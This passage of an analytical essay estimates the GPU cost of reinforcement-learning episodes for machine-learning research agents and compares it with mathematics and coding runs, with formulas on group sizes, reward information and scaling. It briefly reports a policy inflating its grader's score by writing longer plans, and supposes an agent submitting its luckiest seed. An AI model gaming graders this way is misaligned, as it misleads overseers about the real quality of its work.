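The full cost is unknown because the description of the infrastructure omits the number of GPUs used to generate text and train the policy, as well as the bill for Codex. If generation and updates took 0.04 GPU-hours per episode, as in the coding run by Chen and colleagues, they would add about 2,100 GPU-hours. The real figure could be several times higher, because these episodes can fill a context of 128,000 tokens.

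### A judge for every episode

No simple program can decide whether a scaled-down experiment supports a paper's claim. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write a rubric for each task without seeing the original figure. Codex then scored each attempt against that rubric, with access to the figure, the agent's code and the full record of the episode. The reward was the average of five scores between 0 and 1, which covered how closely the figures matched, whether the results supported the claim, whether the experiment tested what the paper describes, how well the agent used its budget, and whether the agent acted honestly.

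Judging also takes compute. Each judge had 10 minutes and the same hardware as the agent so that it could rerun code. From update 491 on, three judges scored every episode to reduce noise. If each used the GPU slice for the full 10 minutes, judging would have added 30 minutes of GPU time to a one-hour episode. The run's roughly 80,000 judging sessions could have taken up to 1,900 H200-hours, on top of the cost of running GPT-5.5.

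In return, partial successes earn partial rewards, which matters because complete replications are rare. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on reproducing results from 100 recent papers. The best agent succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models. When agents had to write the code themselves, the best success rate was 15%. At that rate, a pass-or-fail reward would waste 27% of groups of eight attempts because all eight would fail, or more if failures cluster on the hardest papers.

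The judge also estimates how much each turn contributed. It assigns each turn k a weight u_k, and the trainer multiplies the episode's advantage by this weight for every token in the turn. The weights satisfy

Σ u_k n_k = Σ n_k

where n_k is the number of tokens in turn k. Suppose an episode has one turn of 100 tokens and one of 300, and the judge gives half of the credit to each. The weights are then 2 and 2/3. The short turn counts more per token, while the total stays at 400.

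When Falck and colleagues restarted training without these weights, from a late version of the policy and with equal credit for all turns, the average reward collapsed after 50 updates. Another run, in which the policy had to write all the code itself, collapsed after about 300 updates. At 80 one-hour episodes per update, that run could have used 3,400 H200-hours on experiments. A laboratory has to budget for failed runs like these as well as the successful one.

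### How much better the trained agent became

Before training, the policy did worse than every other agent in the comparison, even with Codex as a tool. After training, Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Its average score on the test tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's.

The 60% is more informative than the 73%, because Faraday had practised on the tasks behind the 73%. The same kind of judge produced both figures and the training reward. On ten tasks chosen because two versions of the judge disagreed, the rubric judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.19 with those of human experts, compared with 0.30 between two humans. In a separate comparison, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but Falck and colleagues had selected cases in which the judge put Faraday far ahead. The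 improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

They also tested whether better instructions could produce the same gain. Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote GPT-5.5's prompt over 24 rounds, using the judge's feedback on 80 attempts per round. The final prompt was not meaningfully better than the original. But this search used 1,920 episodes and training used 52,720, so the comparison was far from equal in compute.

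Reinforcement learning seems to have worked for Falck and colleagues and failed for Si and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Falck and colleagues report the average score over eight attempts, and by that measure Si and colleagues' policy also improved. The average is a sensible goal for a replication agent, which needs to be reliable. An agent that looks for new methods can fail many times as long as it succeeds once, and raising its average score may make that success less likely.

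It is also unclear how well the skills Faraday learned from small experiments carry over to large ones. Falck and colleagues tried eight full-scale replications, each with up to eight hours and eight B300s, a newer Nvidia GPU. Faraday scored higher than Claude on five of them. This evidence is weak because there was only one attempt per task and they had not checked the judge against humans at this scale. In training at that scale, one episode could use 64 GPU-hours, about 450 times as many as a one-hour episode on a seventh of a GPU.

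### Rewards without experiments

A laboratory can avoid running experiments by rewarding the research plan instead of the result. Goel, Hazra and colleagues did this at Meta in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). They used language models to extract 6,872 research goals, each with a rubric of ten requirements, from machine-learning papers. One goal asks for a way to improve the documentation that language models read before using software tools, and one of its requirements is that the method be fully automatic.

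The policy reads a goal and writes a plan. A frozen copy of the original model then grades it, and the main part of the reward is

score = requirements satisfied / total requirements

A plan satisfies a requirement only if the relevant part also follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. The grader can be the same model as the untrained policy because it is given the rubric, which makes judging a plan easier than writing one.

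With no experiments to run, compute is needed only to generate the plan, grade it and update the policy. For a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only 3 billion parameters per token, this should take a small fraction of a GPU-hour per plan, so GRPO could use thousands of plans with the compute needed for one pre-training update in Si and colleagues' run.

In a study that took 225 hours of experts' time, machine-learning researchers preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's on 70% of goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. But they judged the plans by reading them, and nobody ran the experiments. Si and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models' ideas looked convincing but proved ineffective when human researchers carried them out. A grader that only reads plans could reward ideas that don't work in practice.

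In early experiments, the policy also raised its score without improving its ideas by writing much longer plans. A longer plan is more likely to mention each requirement, and language models tend to rate long answers higher. Goel and colleagues then strictly limited the length of the plan, but not of the reasoning before it.

Other groups still run experiments but try to run fewer. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) identifies execution as the bottleneck in training research agents and proposes learned models of the environment as a remedy. Such a model predicts results much faster than experiments produce them, but a policy trained on its predictions may learn to exploit its errors. In *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), GPT-5 works through automatically generated research tasks and a smaller model learns to imitate it. The experiments run only once, when GPT-5 produces the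 examples, and training the smaller model requires no further experiments. However, imitation doesn't reward the smaller model for finding something GPT-5 missed.

A laboratory could also combine plan rewards with experiments by first training a policy on thousands of graded plans, then reserving its GPU-hours for a shorter run in which the policy carries out plans. The policy would start that run with fewer ideas that fail for obvious reasons, so more of the experiments would be informative. Whether this saves compute depends on how well a plan's grade predicts its result, which the laboratory could check by running a few hundred graded plans before starting a full training run.

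## Costs compared with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding

The training runs on machine-learning tasks used anywhere from less than 0.1 to more than 3 GPU-hours of experiments per episode. Most reinforcement learning on language models uses mathematics or coding tasks instead. For several of those runs, the published figures are enough to calculate the cost of an episode:

GPU-hours per episode = GPUs × hours / (updates × tasks per update × group size)

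The result covers all GPU time, including time spent generating text, updating the policy and sitting idle. It leaves out CPUs, which run the tests in most coding tasks.

### Mathematics

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero to reason at length. The model had 671 billion parameters and used 37 billion of them for each token. The tasks were mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. Training took 198 hours on 512 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek updated the model 10,400 times, each time using 32 questions with 16 answers per question.

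These published figures imply 5.3 million episodes and about 101,000 H800-hours, an average of 0.019 H800-hours (69 GPU-seconds) per episode over the whole run. Late episodes must have used more GPU time than early ones, because the answers grew longer during training and DeepSeek raised the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates.

In each round, the policy wrote 8,192 answers, which the trainer split into 16 updates. The run therefore had 650 rounds of about 18 minutes each, and in an average round even the longest answer took less than 18 minutes.

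Generating the answer and training on it account for nearly all of the compute in a mathematics episode. Checking a numerical answer against the correct one takes almost no time. Running a submitted program against test cases takes longer, so DeepSeek ran these checks while the policy was still generating other answers.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that generating answers used about five times as much compute as training for its 32-billion-parameter model and 14 times as much for a smaller one. The larger model was trained on 28 machines with eight H100s each, 20 for generating answers and 8 for updates. Answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for them. The figure of 14 appears to include only the time the training machines were busy. Calculated that way, the ratio for the larger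 model would be 10.

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the cost of an answer. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter and token, so an answer of 10,000 tokens requires

6 × 32 billion × 10,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10^15 operations

An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 10% to 40% of that speed, training on one answer takes 5 to 19 seconds on one H100. The training machines were busy for a quarter of the time and made up 8 of the 28 machines, so the whole system would have used 70 to 270 GPU-seconds per answer, or 0.02 to 0.08 H100-hours. Across this range of speeds, the estimate is at or above the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

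Small policies need much less compute. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics to write summaries for a frozen model of the same size. The 80 updates took 18 H100-hours. If each update used 64 to 512 episodes, an episode took between 2 and 13 H100-seconds, or at most 0.004 H100-hours.

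### Coding

In a typical software-engineering task, the agent receives a code repository and a bug report and must fix the bug. Each episode needs its own container, an isolated copy of the software environment, so that the agent's commands don't affect other episodes. At the end, the system runs the repository's tests to determine the reward.

Together AI and Agentica's *DeepSWE* (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B on 4,500 such tasks. The run took six days on 64 H100s, with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per update. After 200 updates, the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real bug reports, rose from 23% to 42%. If those 200 updates filled the six days, each episode took 0.09 H100-hours on average.

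The average update cycle then took 43 minutes. Episodes were limited to 20 minutes, and the tests to 5 minutes instead of the benchmark's usual 30. At least 18 minutes of the average cycle therefore went to other work, probably mostly the update itself.

Another run with the same training software used a similar amount of compute. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, trained the smaller Qwen3-14B on 64 A100s for six to eight days and reported results after 270 and 400 updates.

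| | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DeepSWE | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | | | |
| GPUs | 512 H800s | 64 H100s | 64 A100s |
| Duration | 198 hours | 6 days | 6–8 days |
| Updates | 10,400 | 200 | 270 or 400 |
| Tasks per update × group size | 32 × 16 | 64 × 8 | 64 × 8 |
| Limit on an episode | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 | 20 minutes, plus 5 for tests | 40 turns |
| **Derived** | | | |
| Episodes | 5.3 million | 102,400 | 138,240 or 204,800 |
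| GPU-hours in the run | 101,000 | 9,200 | 9,200–12,300 |
| GPU-hours per episode | 0.019 | 0.09 | 0.045–0.09 |

The range in the last column runs from the shortest duration with the most updates to the longest duration with the fewest. By these figures, a coding episode took about two to five times as many GPU-hours as a mathematics episode, even though the coding policies were much smaller. Chen and colleagues' coding run falls in between, at just under 0.04 GPU-hours per episode.

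Other agent tasks can use as much compute even when there is no software to build. *Glasseek* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching for information. The 100 updates took 48 hours on 32 GPUs, and each update used eight attempts at each of 16 questions. This is 0.12 GPU-hours per episode, likely because of long histories and time spent waiting for search results.

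A full training run on coding tasks can use fairly little compute. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports 168 to 401 GPU-hours per run for a 9-billion-parameter policy on a machine with eight AMD MI355X GPUs. Each run therefore took about one to two days, even though an episode could include 80 tool calls and 128,000 tokens of text.

### Getting more from each coding episode

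Wu and colleagues wanted a training signal even from groups in which every attempt failed, so they had the policy compare pairs of failed attempts at the same task and judge which made more progress, for example by finding the right file. They turned these judgments into bonuses and penalties of at most 0.15, while a successful fix always earned 1.

With 400 updates, this raised Qwen3-14B's average success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 32.1% to 34.7%. The gain was modest but appeared in all three combinations of model size and training length. The comparisons require more text generation but no new episodes.

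This trade would be even better for machine-learning research, where reading the logs of eight attempts takes far less compute than running another eight. However, Wu and colleagues showed the judge the correct fix for each bug. An open-ended research task has no such reference solution, so the judgments would probably be less reliable.

### Writing, running commands and testing

For coding, the agent's turns usually take up most of an episode's time, rather than the final tests. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) reports times for a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 300-second limit on the agent's work. The agent's turns, which include writing and running commands, took 252 seconds on average, and scoring took 16 seconds, about 6% of the total.

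The paper's main proposal is to run episodes without containers, which cut scoring time to 10 seconds. But the agent's turns then took 267 seconds, so the episode was no shorter overall.

*Reproducing OSS Agentic-RL Recipes*, a log of attempts to repeat published training runs, contains several smaller examples. In one, a 7-billion-parameter policy learned to do tasks in a computer terminal, such as creating an access key or writing a report from a settings file. Running a batch of 256 episodes and updating the policy took 8 to 9 minutes on four H100s, or about 0.002 GPU-hours per episode. In another, an 8-billion-parameter policy took 17 minutes per batch on eight H100s, or about 0.009 GPU-hours per episode.

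The log describes running commands, not GPU computation, as the bottleneck in every run that uses containers or terminals. This is plausible for the slower run, but in the faster one, episodes took only about 45% of each cycle and training took most of the rest, so removing every container delay would have saved less than half the time.

Waiting for another company's model can waste more GPU time than waiting for a container. The log also describes a run in which the agent practised customer service with a simulated customer, a Google model accessed over the internet. Each update took about 20 minutes on four H100s, and training took only 4 of those minutes. The GPUs that served the policy were almost completely idle while the episodes ran. A machine-learning research run that relies on an outside model to write code or judge results, as Falck and colleagues' did, could leave its GPUs idle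 in the same way.

### Starting and running the sandbox

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) measures the delays caused by the system that hosts the agent's environment. It compares single containers, containers managed by the cluster software Kubernetes, cloud virtual machines, and hosted sandboxes, which are ready-made environments that another company runs.

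All five authors work at Daytona, a company that sells hosted sandboxes. The hosted sandbox had the fastest typical start in their tests, but the paper does not name the product and has no conflict-of-interest statement. Other groups should repeat the comparison before a laboratory uses the rankings to choose a system.

The options differed most in cold-start time, the time from requesting a new environment to running the first command. On very light tasks, the slowest option took up to 110 times as long as the fastest. The gap between the virtual machine and the hosted sandbox shrank to a factor of 1.9 when the task included downloading a repository, applying a fix and running tests.

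Graviet and colleagues also timed a fixed sequence of 150 actions. It took 23.4 seconds on the fastest system and 42.5 on the slowest, excluding the time a model would need to choose the actions. They then multiplied such delays by a million episodes:

| Extra delay | Added hours over a million episodes |
|---|---|
| 1 second per episode | 278 |
| 10 milliseconds per action, with 150 actions | 417 |
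| 100 milliseconds per action, with 150 actions | 4,167 |
| Slowest system instead of fastest, with 150 actions | 5,316 |

The slowest system needs 1.8 times as many worker-hours as the fastest. A worker-hour is one hour of a machine hosting an environment. Most of these machines have no GPU, so worker-hours cannot be added to the GPU-hours in the other tables.

The effect on a real run also depends on how many episodes run in parallel. DeepSWE ran all 512 episodes of an update at the same time, so an extra 19 seconds per episode would have delayed each of its 200 updates by 19 seconds. The total delay would have been about an hour, less than 1% of the six days. These delays matter much less for a 12-hour machine-learning experiment than for a short coding episode, since 19 seconds is only about 0.04% of 12 hours.

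Overload and failures can add more to the cost than typical delays do. DeepSWE used 512 containers per update, which, together with those of parallel experiments, crashed the software that managed them. Together AI then spread the containers over a cluster that could grow to more than 1,000 processor cores, and stored the environments on local disks so they would start quickly. The 0.09 GPU-hours don't include the cost of that cluster.

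### Repairing scientific code

Some coding tasks require a scientific calculation to determine the reward. *ScienceIDE* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks from simulation software used in fields such as astrophysics and ocean science. In most of them, the agent must repair a defect that the researchers planted in the code. The scoring program then compiles the code, runs the simulation and checks whether physical quantities match the reference results closely enough.

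The reward gives partial credit for improvement over the broken code:

reward = max(0, (r − f) / (1 − f))

Here r is the score of the repaired code and f is the score of the broken code. If the broken code scores 0.4, a repair that scores 0.7 earns 0.5.

Geng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy separately on two programs, a plasma simulator and an ocean chemistry simulator. Each run used 24 H20 GPUs, eight for generation and 16 for updates. An attempt could take up to 2,700 seconds and its scoring up to 900, so an episode could last an hour. Up to 16 episodes could run at once, and each update used eight attempts at each of 16 tasks.

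A representative update cycle took 3,210 seconds. That gives

24 × 3,210 / 3,600 / 128 ≈ 0.17 H20-hours per episode

At most 16 episodes ran at a time, so the 128 episodes must have averaged about 400 seconds or less to fit into 3,210 seconds. If this cycle was typical, most episodes finished long before the one-hour limit.

The update used most of the GPU time, taking 2,069 of the 3,210 seconds. The simulations used less because the episodes ran in containers on ordinary processors. Episodes in the plasma run had about 35 turns at the start and 25 at the end, with roughly 1,100 tokens per turn, so the early episodes had nearly 40,000 tokens each. Training on episodes that long takes a lot of computation even with a small policy.

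Geng and colleagues report results after 30 updates, or 3,840 episodes. At the rate above, those updates took about 640 H20-hours. On tasks held out of training, the average reward rose from 0.357 to 0.857 for the plasma code and from 0.286 to 0.571 for the ocean code. These tasks came from the same two programs as the training tasks, and the instructions included the file and line of the defect and the type of edit needed. Episodes would probably be longer if the agent had to find the defect without these hints.

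At the start of the plasma run, 39.5% of episodes were cut off because they reached the limit on turns or text. In an earlier run, Geng and colleagues had treated such episodes as ordinary failures, and the policy learned to write ever shorter turns until its reward collapsed. They fixed this by keeping the rewards of cut-off episodes in the group average but not training on their text. The laboratory still pays to generate these episodes, which are the longest, although they contribute to training only indirectly.

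By the end of the plasma run, only 6.6% of episodes were cut off, but 47.5% of groups had identical rewards, so the compute per informative episode was almost twice the compute per episode.

### How comparable are the GPU-hours?

One GPU can do in an hour what takes another several hours. The A100 has about a third of the H100's peak computing speed, so Wu and colleagues' episodes took less computation than DeepSWE's even if both used 0.09 GPU-hours. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing speed but slightly faster memory. Updates depend mainly on computing speed, while generating long answers depends largely on memory speed. The H20 can therefore be a good choice for generation but a poor one for updates, so no single factor converts its hours into H100-hours.

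Policy size makes a similar difference to the compute used per episode. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the terminal tasks used about 0.002 GPU-hours per episode, roughly a ninth of the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's mathematics problems, even though the agent had to run commands for up to 16 turns. Training DeepSeek's model on those terminal tasks would have used far more compute. But the time a machine-learning experiment takes depends on the code and the hardware, not on the size of the policy that wrote the script.

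The comparison below therefore shows orders of magnitude. The figures for mathematics, coding and scientific code cover the policy's generation and updates. Those for machine-learning tasks cover only the experiments, except where the table adds the policy's compute.

| Type of episode | GPU-hours | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and similar problems | 0.02–0.08 (H800 or H100) | Up to 18 |
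| Coding | 0.04–0.09 (various GPUs) | 4.5 on average with a small policy, up to 25 in DeepSWE |
| Repairing scientific code | 0.17 (H20) | Up to 7 on average, with a limit of 60 |
| Shortened competition task, one script | 0.15 (RTX 4090), plus 0.03 (H200) for the policy | 9 |
| Shortened competition task, 20 turns on tiny datasets | 0.08 (H200) | 5, or 15 with writing time |
| Full competition task | Up to 12 (H200) | Up to 720 |
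| Small replication on a seventh of a GPU | 0.07–0.14 (H200) | 30–60 |
| Language-model training experiment on eight GPUs | 3.3 | 25 |

The mathematics and coding figures are mostly derived from published hardware, durations and batch sizes. The upper end of the mathematics range is based on the estimate for Olmo 3. The coding range excludes the small terminal tasks.

Shortened machine-learning tasks use about as much compute as coding tasks. A full competition task uses up to about 130 times as much as a DeepSWE episode and about 600 times as much as a DeepSeek-R1-Zero answer. Running time alone is a poor guide to compute use. A language-model training experiment runs no longer than the longest DeepSWE episodes, but it occupies eight GPUs throughout and uses about 37 times as many GPU-hours as an average DeepSWE episode.

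However, the length of an episode affects how long training takes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero averaged one update every 69 seconds. If each update had to wait for a 12-hour experiment, its 10,400 updates would take about 14 years, however many GPUs the laboratory had.

### Why the gap is shrinking

Mathematics and coding episodes are becoming longer. *DeepSeekMath* capped answers at 1,024 tokens in 2024, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero's limit reached 65,536 and recent coding agents can use 128,000. Longer episodes take more compute to generate and to train on, and the compute can grow faster than the length. This is because the model attends to all the earlier text for each new token, and long histories take up memory that other episodes could use.

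Suppose a mathematics episode and a research episode contain the same amount of text, and generating and training on that text costs P GPU-hours. If the research episode also uses E GPU-hours for experiments, the ratio of their costs is

(P + E) / P = 1 + E / P

For 12 GPU-hours of experiments, the ratio falls as P grows:

| Cost of the text (P) | Research episode compared with mathematics episode |
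|---|---|
| 0.02 GPU-hours | 601 times |
| 0.1 GPU-hours | 121 times |
| 1 GPU-hour | 13 times |

For the shortened tasks with 0.08 GPU-hours of experiments, the ratio is only 5 at P = 0.02 and falls to 1.8 at P = 0.1. At P = 0.1, shortening the experiments further would save less than shortening the agent's text.

The ratio shrinks because mathematics and coding use more compute, while research episodes use no less. It could grow again if agents ran larger experiments. The recommendation-system experiments in *MLE Agents* used about 227 GPU-hours each. Even with P at 1 GPU-hour, one such experiment would make an episode use 228 times as much compute as its text alone.

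## How many episodes learning requires

How many episodes a training run needs depends on how much the policy can learn from each one. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy can learn at most a little from each episode, and it learns nothing from many of them.

### Groups with mixed outcomes

GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so a group with pass/fail rewards is useful only if it contains at least one success and one failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of size G has mixed outcomes with probability

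P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that all attempts succeed and that all fail.

| Success probability | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 19% | 34% | 96% |
| 20% | 59% | 83% | over 99% |
| 50% | 88% | 99% | over 99% |

On a task that the policy solves 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight give a signal, compared with nearly all groups of 64. But 64 attempts contain 3.2 successes on average, whether they form one group or eight. If they are split into groups of eight on eight such tasks, about three groups would give a signal and the other five would be wasted. A single group of 64 is rarely wasted but covers only one task. Either way, at 12 GPU-hours per episode, the 64 attempts use 768 GPU-hours.

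The formula overstates the number of useful groups if p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. For example, if the policy solves half of the tasks in 10% of attempts and never solves the other half, its average success rate is still 5%, but only 28% of groups of eight have mixed outcomes. With groups of 64, the share rises only to 50%, because larger groups don't help on tasks the policy never solves.

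Tasks that the policy solves 95% of the time waste as many groups as those it solves 5% of the time. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore drop a mathematics problem permanently once the policy solves it in at least 90% of attempts. This raised the level that performance approached as training continued. Doing the same with research tasks would also free many GPU-hours for harder ones.

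### The information in a reward

Information theory sets a ceiling on what a pass/fail reward can convey. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a success probability of p, the average information per episode is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit at p = 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. *Bits per Sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares this with supervised learning, where the model sees the correct answer and gains −log₂ p bits. At p = 1%, that is 6.6 bits, about 80 times the 0.08 bits from reinforcement learning. A weak model therefore learns far more from seeing correct answers than from being told whether its own answers were right.

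A graded reward can carry more information than a pass/fail one, because a reward with K possible values carries at most log₂ K bits. In Zhou and colleagues' reward, a correctly formatted attempt has six possible outcomes, from no valid file to a gold medal. The maximum is therefore about 2.6 bits, reached only if all six outcomes are equally likely.

A continuous score, such as accuracy, also makes ties rare, so almost every group produces nonzero advantages. These advantages can be misleading, because GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Four attempts that score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 therefore get the same advantages as four that score 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. If the small differences are due to chance, the update reinforces them as strongly as it would large, real ones.

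Khatri and colleagues compared dividing advantages by the standard deviation of each group, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all, and found little difference on mathematics. For noisy research scores, dividing by the batch's standard deviation seems safer, because groups whose scores barely differ would keep tiny advantages.

### Noise between training runs

Training the same neural network twice usually gives two different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. Suppose one script produces models with an average accuracy of 81% and another 80%, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If an agent runs each script once, the better script scores higher only 76% of the time. Averaging k runs divides the standard deviation by √k. With four runs of each script, the better one scores higher 92% of the time,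 but the comparison takes four times the compute.

Noise can remove most of the information that a graded score adds. If the true quality of the policy's scripts has variance V, the noise has variance σ², and both are normally distributed, one score carries

½ log₂(1 + V / σ²)

bits about the quality of the script. With a noise level of 1 point, this is 1.7 bits when the scripts' true quality has a standard deviation of 3 points. It falls to 0.16 bits when that shrinks to half a point, as it might once the policy has settled on similar methods. A graded score can then tell the trainer less than a pass/fail reward on a task that the policy solves 5% of the time.

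Even so, repeating experiments is usually a poor way to spend training compute. If a laboratory can afford N experiments and runs each script k times, the variance of the average score is

(k × V + σ²) / N

This is smallest at k = 1, because a new script gives the trainer evidence about another of the policy's choices, while repeating an old script only reduces the noise in its score. Repeats are worthwhile when a laboratory wants to know whether a particular result is real. They also help if the reward depends on the best score in an episode, since an agent could otherwise rerun one script with many random seeds and submit the luckiest result.

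Khatri and colleagues' experiments show how much noise a research agent might face. They trained a model three times with the same method, and the estimated ceiling on its pass rate varied by up to 0.015 in either direction. They treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Calculating the model's final layer more precisely raised the ceiling of an early version from 0.52 to 0.61, a difference large enough to detect with a single run. But when they removed components from the finished method one at a time, the ceilings stayed within the margin of error, even though each run used 16,000 GPU-hours.

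### How performance grows with compute

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, on Nvidia GB200s. Khatri and colleagues mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it every 100 updates on 1,000 others. After an initial phase, its pass rate followed an S-shaped (sigmoidal) curve:

R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R_0 is the initial pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used so far. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

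The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates. A curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely, with A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours. With these values, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000, so the second half of the run added only about 5 percentage points.

Such predictions depend on the curve chosen. A power law that Khatri and colleagues fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem.

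If the batch size of 2,048 counts answers rather than problems, the longest run had about 15 million episodes, almost three times as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. With a batch of 768 answers, half of the gain took about 2,500 GPU-hours and roughly 1.3 million episodes.

Training runs on research tasks have been far smaller. Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most of their fits because early progress didn't follow the curve. That phase covers about 1,000 updates and 770,000 episodes. Among the research runs described earlier whose length is known, Falck and colleagues' had the most updates, with 659 updates and 52,720 episodes.

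The reward rose fastest in the initial phase, so a research run of a few hundred updates may get the gains that take the least compute. But early results don't reliably show which method will do best in a longer run. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, smaller batches did better at first, while larger ones reached a higher ceiling.

More episodes also can't make up for a poor method. If the fitted ceiling was right, the version that levelled off at 0.52 would not have reached 0.61 however long it trained.

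### Dividing a fixed number of episodes

A laboratory with a fixed number of episodes can use them for more updates, more tasks per update or larger groups. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 H200-hours to compare these choices on mathematics problems with pass/fail rewards. They tested group sizes from 8 to 2,048, mainly with a 7-billion-parameter model, and checked the results on two other models.

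The best group size grew with the budget and then levelled off. With small groups, the model learned quickly but stopped improving sooner. On problems that the untrained model solved 30% to 60% of the time, the best size levelled off at about 512. The number of problems per update made little difference within a moderate range.

The best group size levelled off at a lower value on hard problems, which the untrained model solved at most 6.25% of the time. Larger groups helped the model solve more problems at least occasionally, but they also used many episodes on problems it never solved. Smaller groups allowed more updates from the same number of episodes, and these updates improved the model on problems it already sometimes solved.

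Cheng and colleagues also tested whether large groups help because they make the group average more accurate. They sampled 256 answers per problem to calculate the advantages but trained on only 64 of them. This worked about as well as using ordinary groups of 64, while training on all 256 worked better. The extra episodes therefore helped because the model learned from more attempts.

Khatri and colleagues found that group size barely mattered, but they compared only sizes from 8 to 32 and kept the total batch fixed. Training runs on research tasks have to stay near this range anyway, because a group of 512 episodes at 12 GPU-hours each would use 6,144 GPU-hours for one task in one update.

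### What carries over to research episodes

Both studies used short problems with a single turn and a pass/fail reward, and Khatri and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work. The formula for mixed outcomes applies unchanged to research tasks with a pass/fail reward. Progress on research tasks probably levels off too, since medal rates and replication scores have an upper limit. But research could require far more or far fewer episodes than the roughly one million needed for half of the gain in mathematics.

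Machine-learning research tasks could require more episodes than mathematics problems. A single reward has to cover 20 or more turns, and scores are noisier than those for mathematics answers. There are also fewer tasks, which makes overfitting more likely. When Cheng and colleagues cut their training set from 6,000 problems to 500, training with groups of 512 began to overfit and validation performance fell. Cai and colleagues had 134 tasks and Falck and colleagues had 242, both well below 500.

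On the other hand, a research episode contains many decisions and error messages, and a policy can improve a lot by learning a few habits, such as saving a valid submission early. This may be why some research runs produced gains after only a few thousand episodes.

Cheng and colleagues' rule also leaves out waiting time. They count the budget in episodes, and on that basis small groups and many updates are better when the budget is small. If each episode takes 12 hours, every synchronous update takes at least that long, so a laboratory with little time might choose larger groups and fewer updates even if the policy learns less.

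### Less information from longer episodes

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that reinforcement learning becomes less efficient as tasks get longer. Ord estimates that a language model learning to predict text gets about 3 bits of information from each token for most of training. A pass/fail reward provides at most 1 bit for the whole episode. That is at most 0.0001 bits per token for a mathematics answer of 10,000 tokens, and at most a millionth of a bit per token for an agent that writes a million tokens.

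In Chan and colleagues' tests, o1-preview wrote about 200,000 tokens per Kaggle competition, so a pass/fail reward would provide at most 1 bit per 200,000 tokens. The token count also leaves out the compute used to run experiments. A 12-hour episode on one GPU uses about 600 times as many GPU-hours as generating one DeepSeek-R1-Zero answer, so the maximum number of bits it can provide per GPU-hour is about 600 times lower.

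Ord points out several limits to this argument. The figures are upper bounds, and a model may not learn everything it could from a token or a reward. Graded rewards can carry more than 1 bit, although he doubts that a model could use more than a few. Some bits are also more useful than others, since knowing whether an experiment worked helps with the task and much of the text on the internet does not.

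In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord looked for signs of this inefficiency in OpenAI's published charts of its models. He estimated that raising a score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 20% to 80% took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Letting the model think for longer achieved the same improvement with 100 times as much compute. He concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning was close to its effective limit. The estimate depends on a few charts, mostly from one benchmark and one company, and some had no numbers on the compute axis.

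A reply in the discussion of *How Well Does RL Scale?* on the forum LessWrong points out a gap between the two essays. If reinforcement learning always needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same progress, it starts far behind, but each further tenfold increase in compute brings as much improvement as before. Low information per episode explains worsening returns only if the amount of information per episode keeps falling during training.

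Growing episode length can have that effect. Suppose the length of an episode grows in proportion to t^k, where t is the number of updates so far. Total compute then grows in proportion to t^(k+1), so

updates ∝ compute^(1 / (k + 1))

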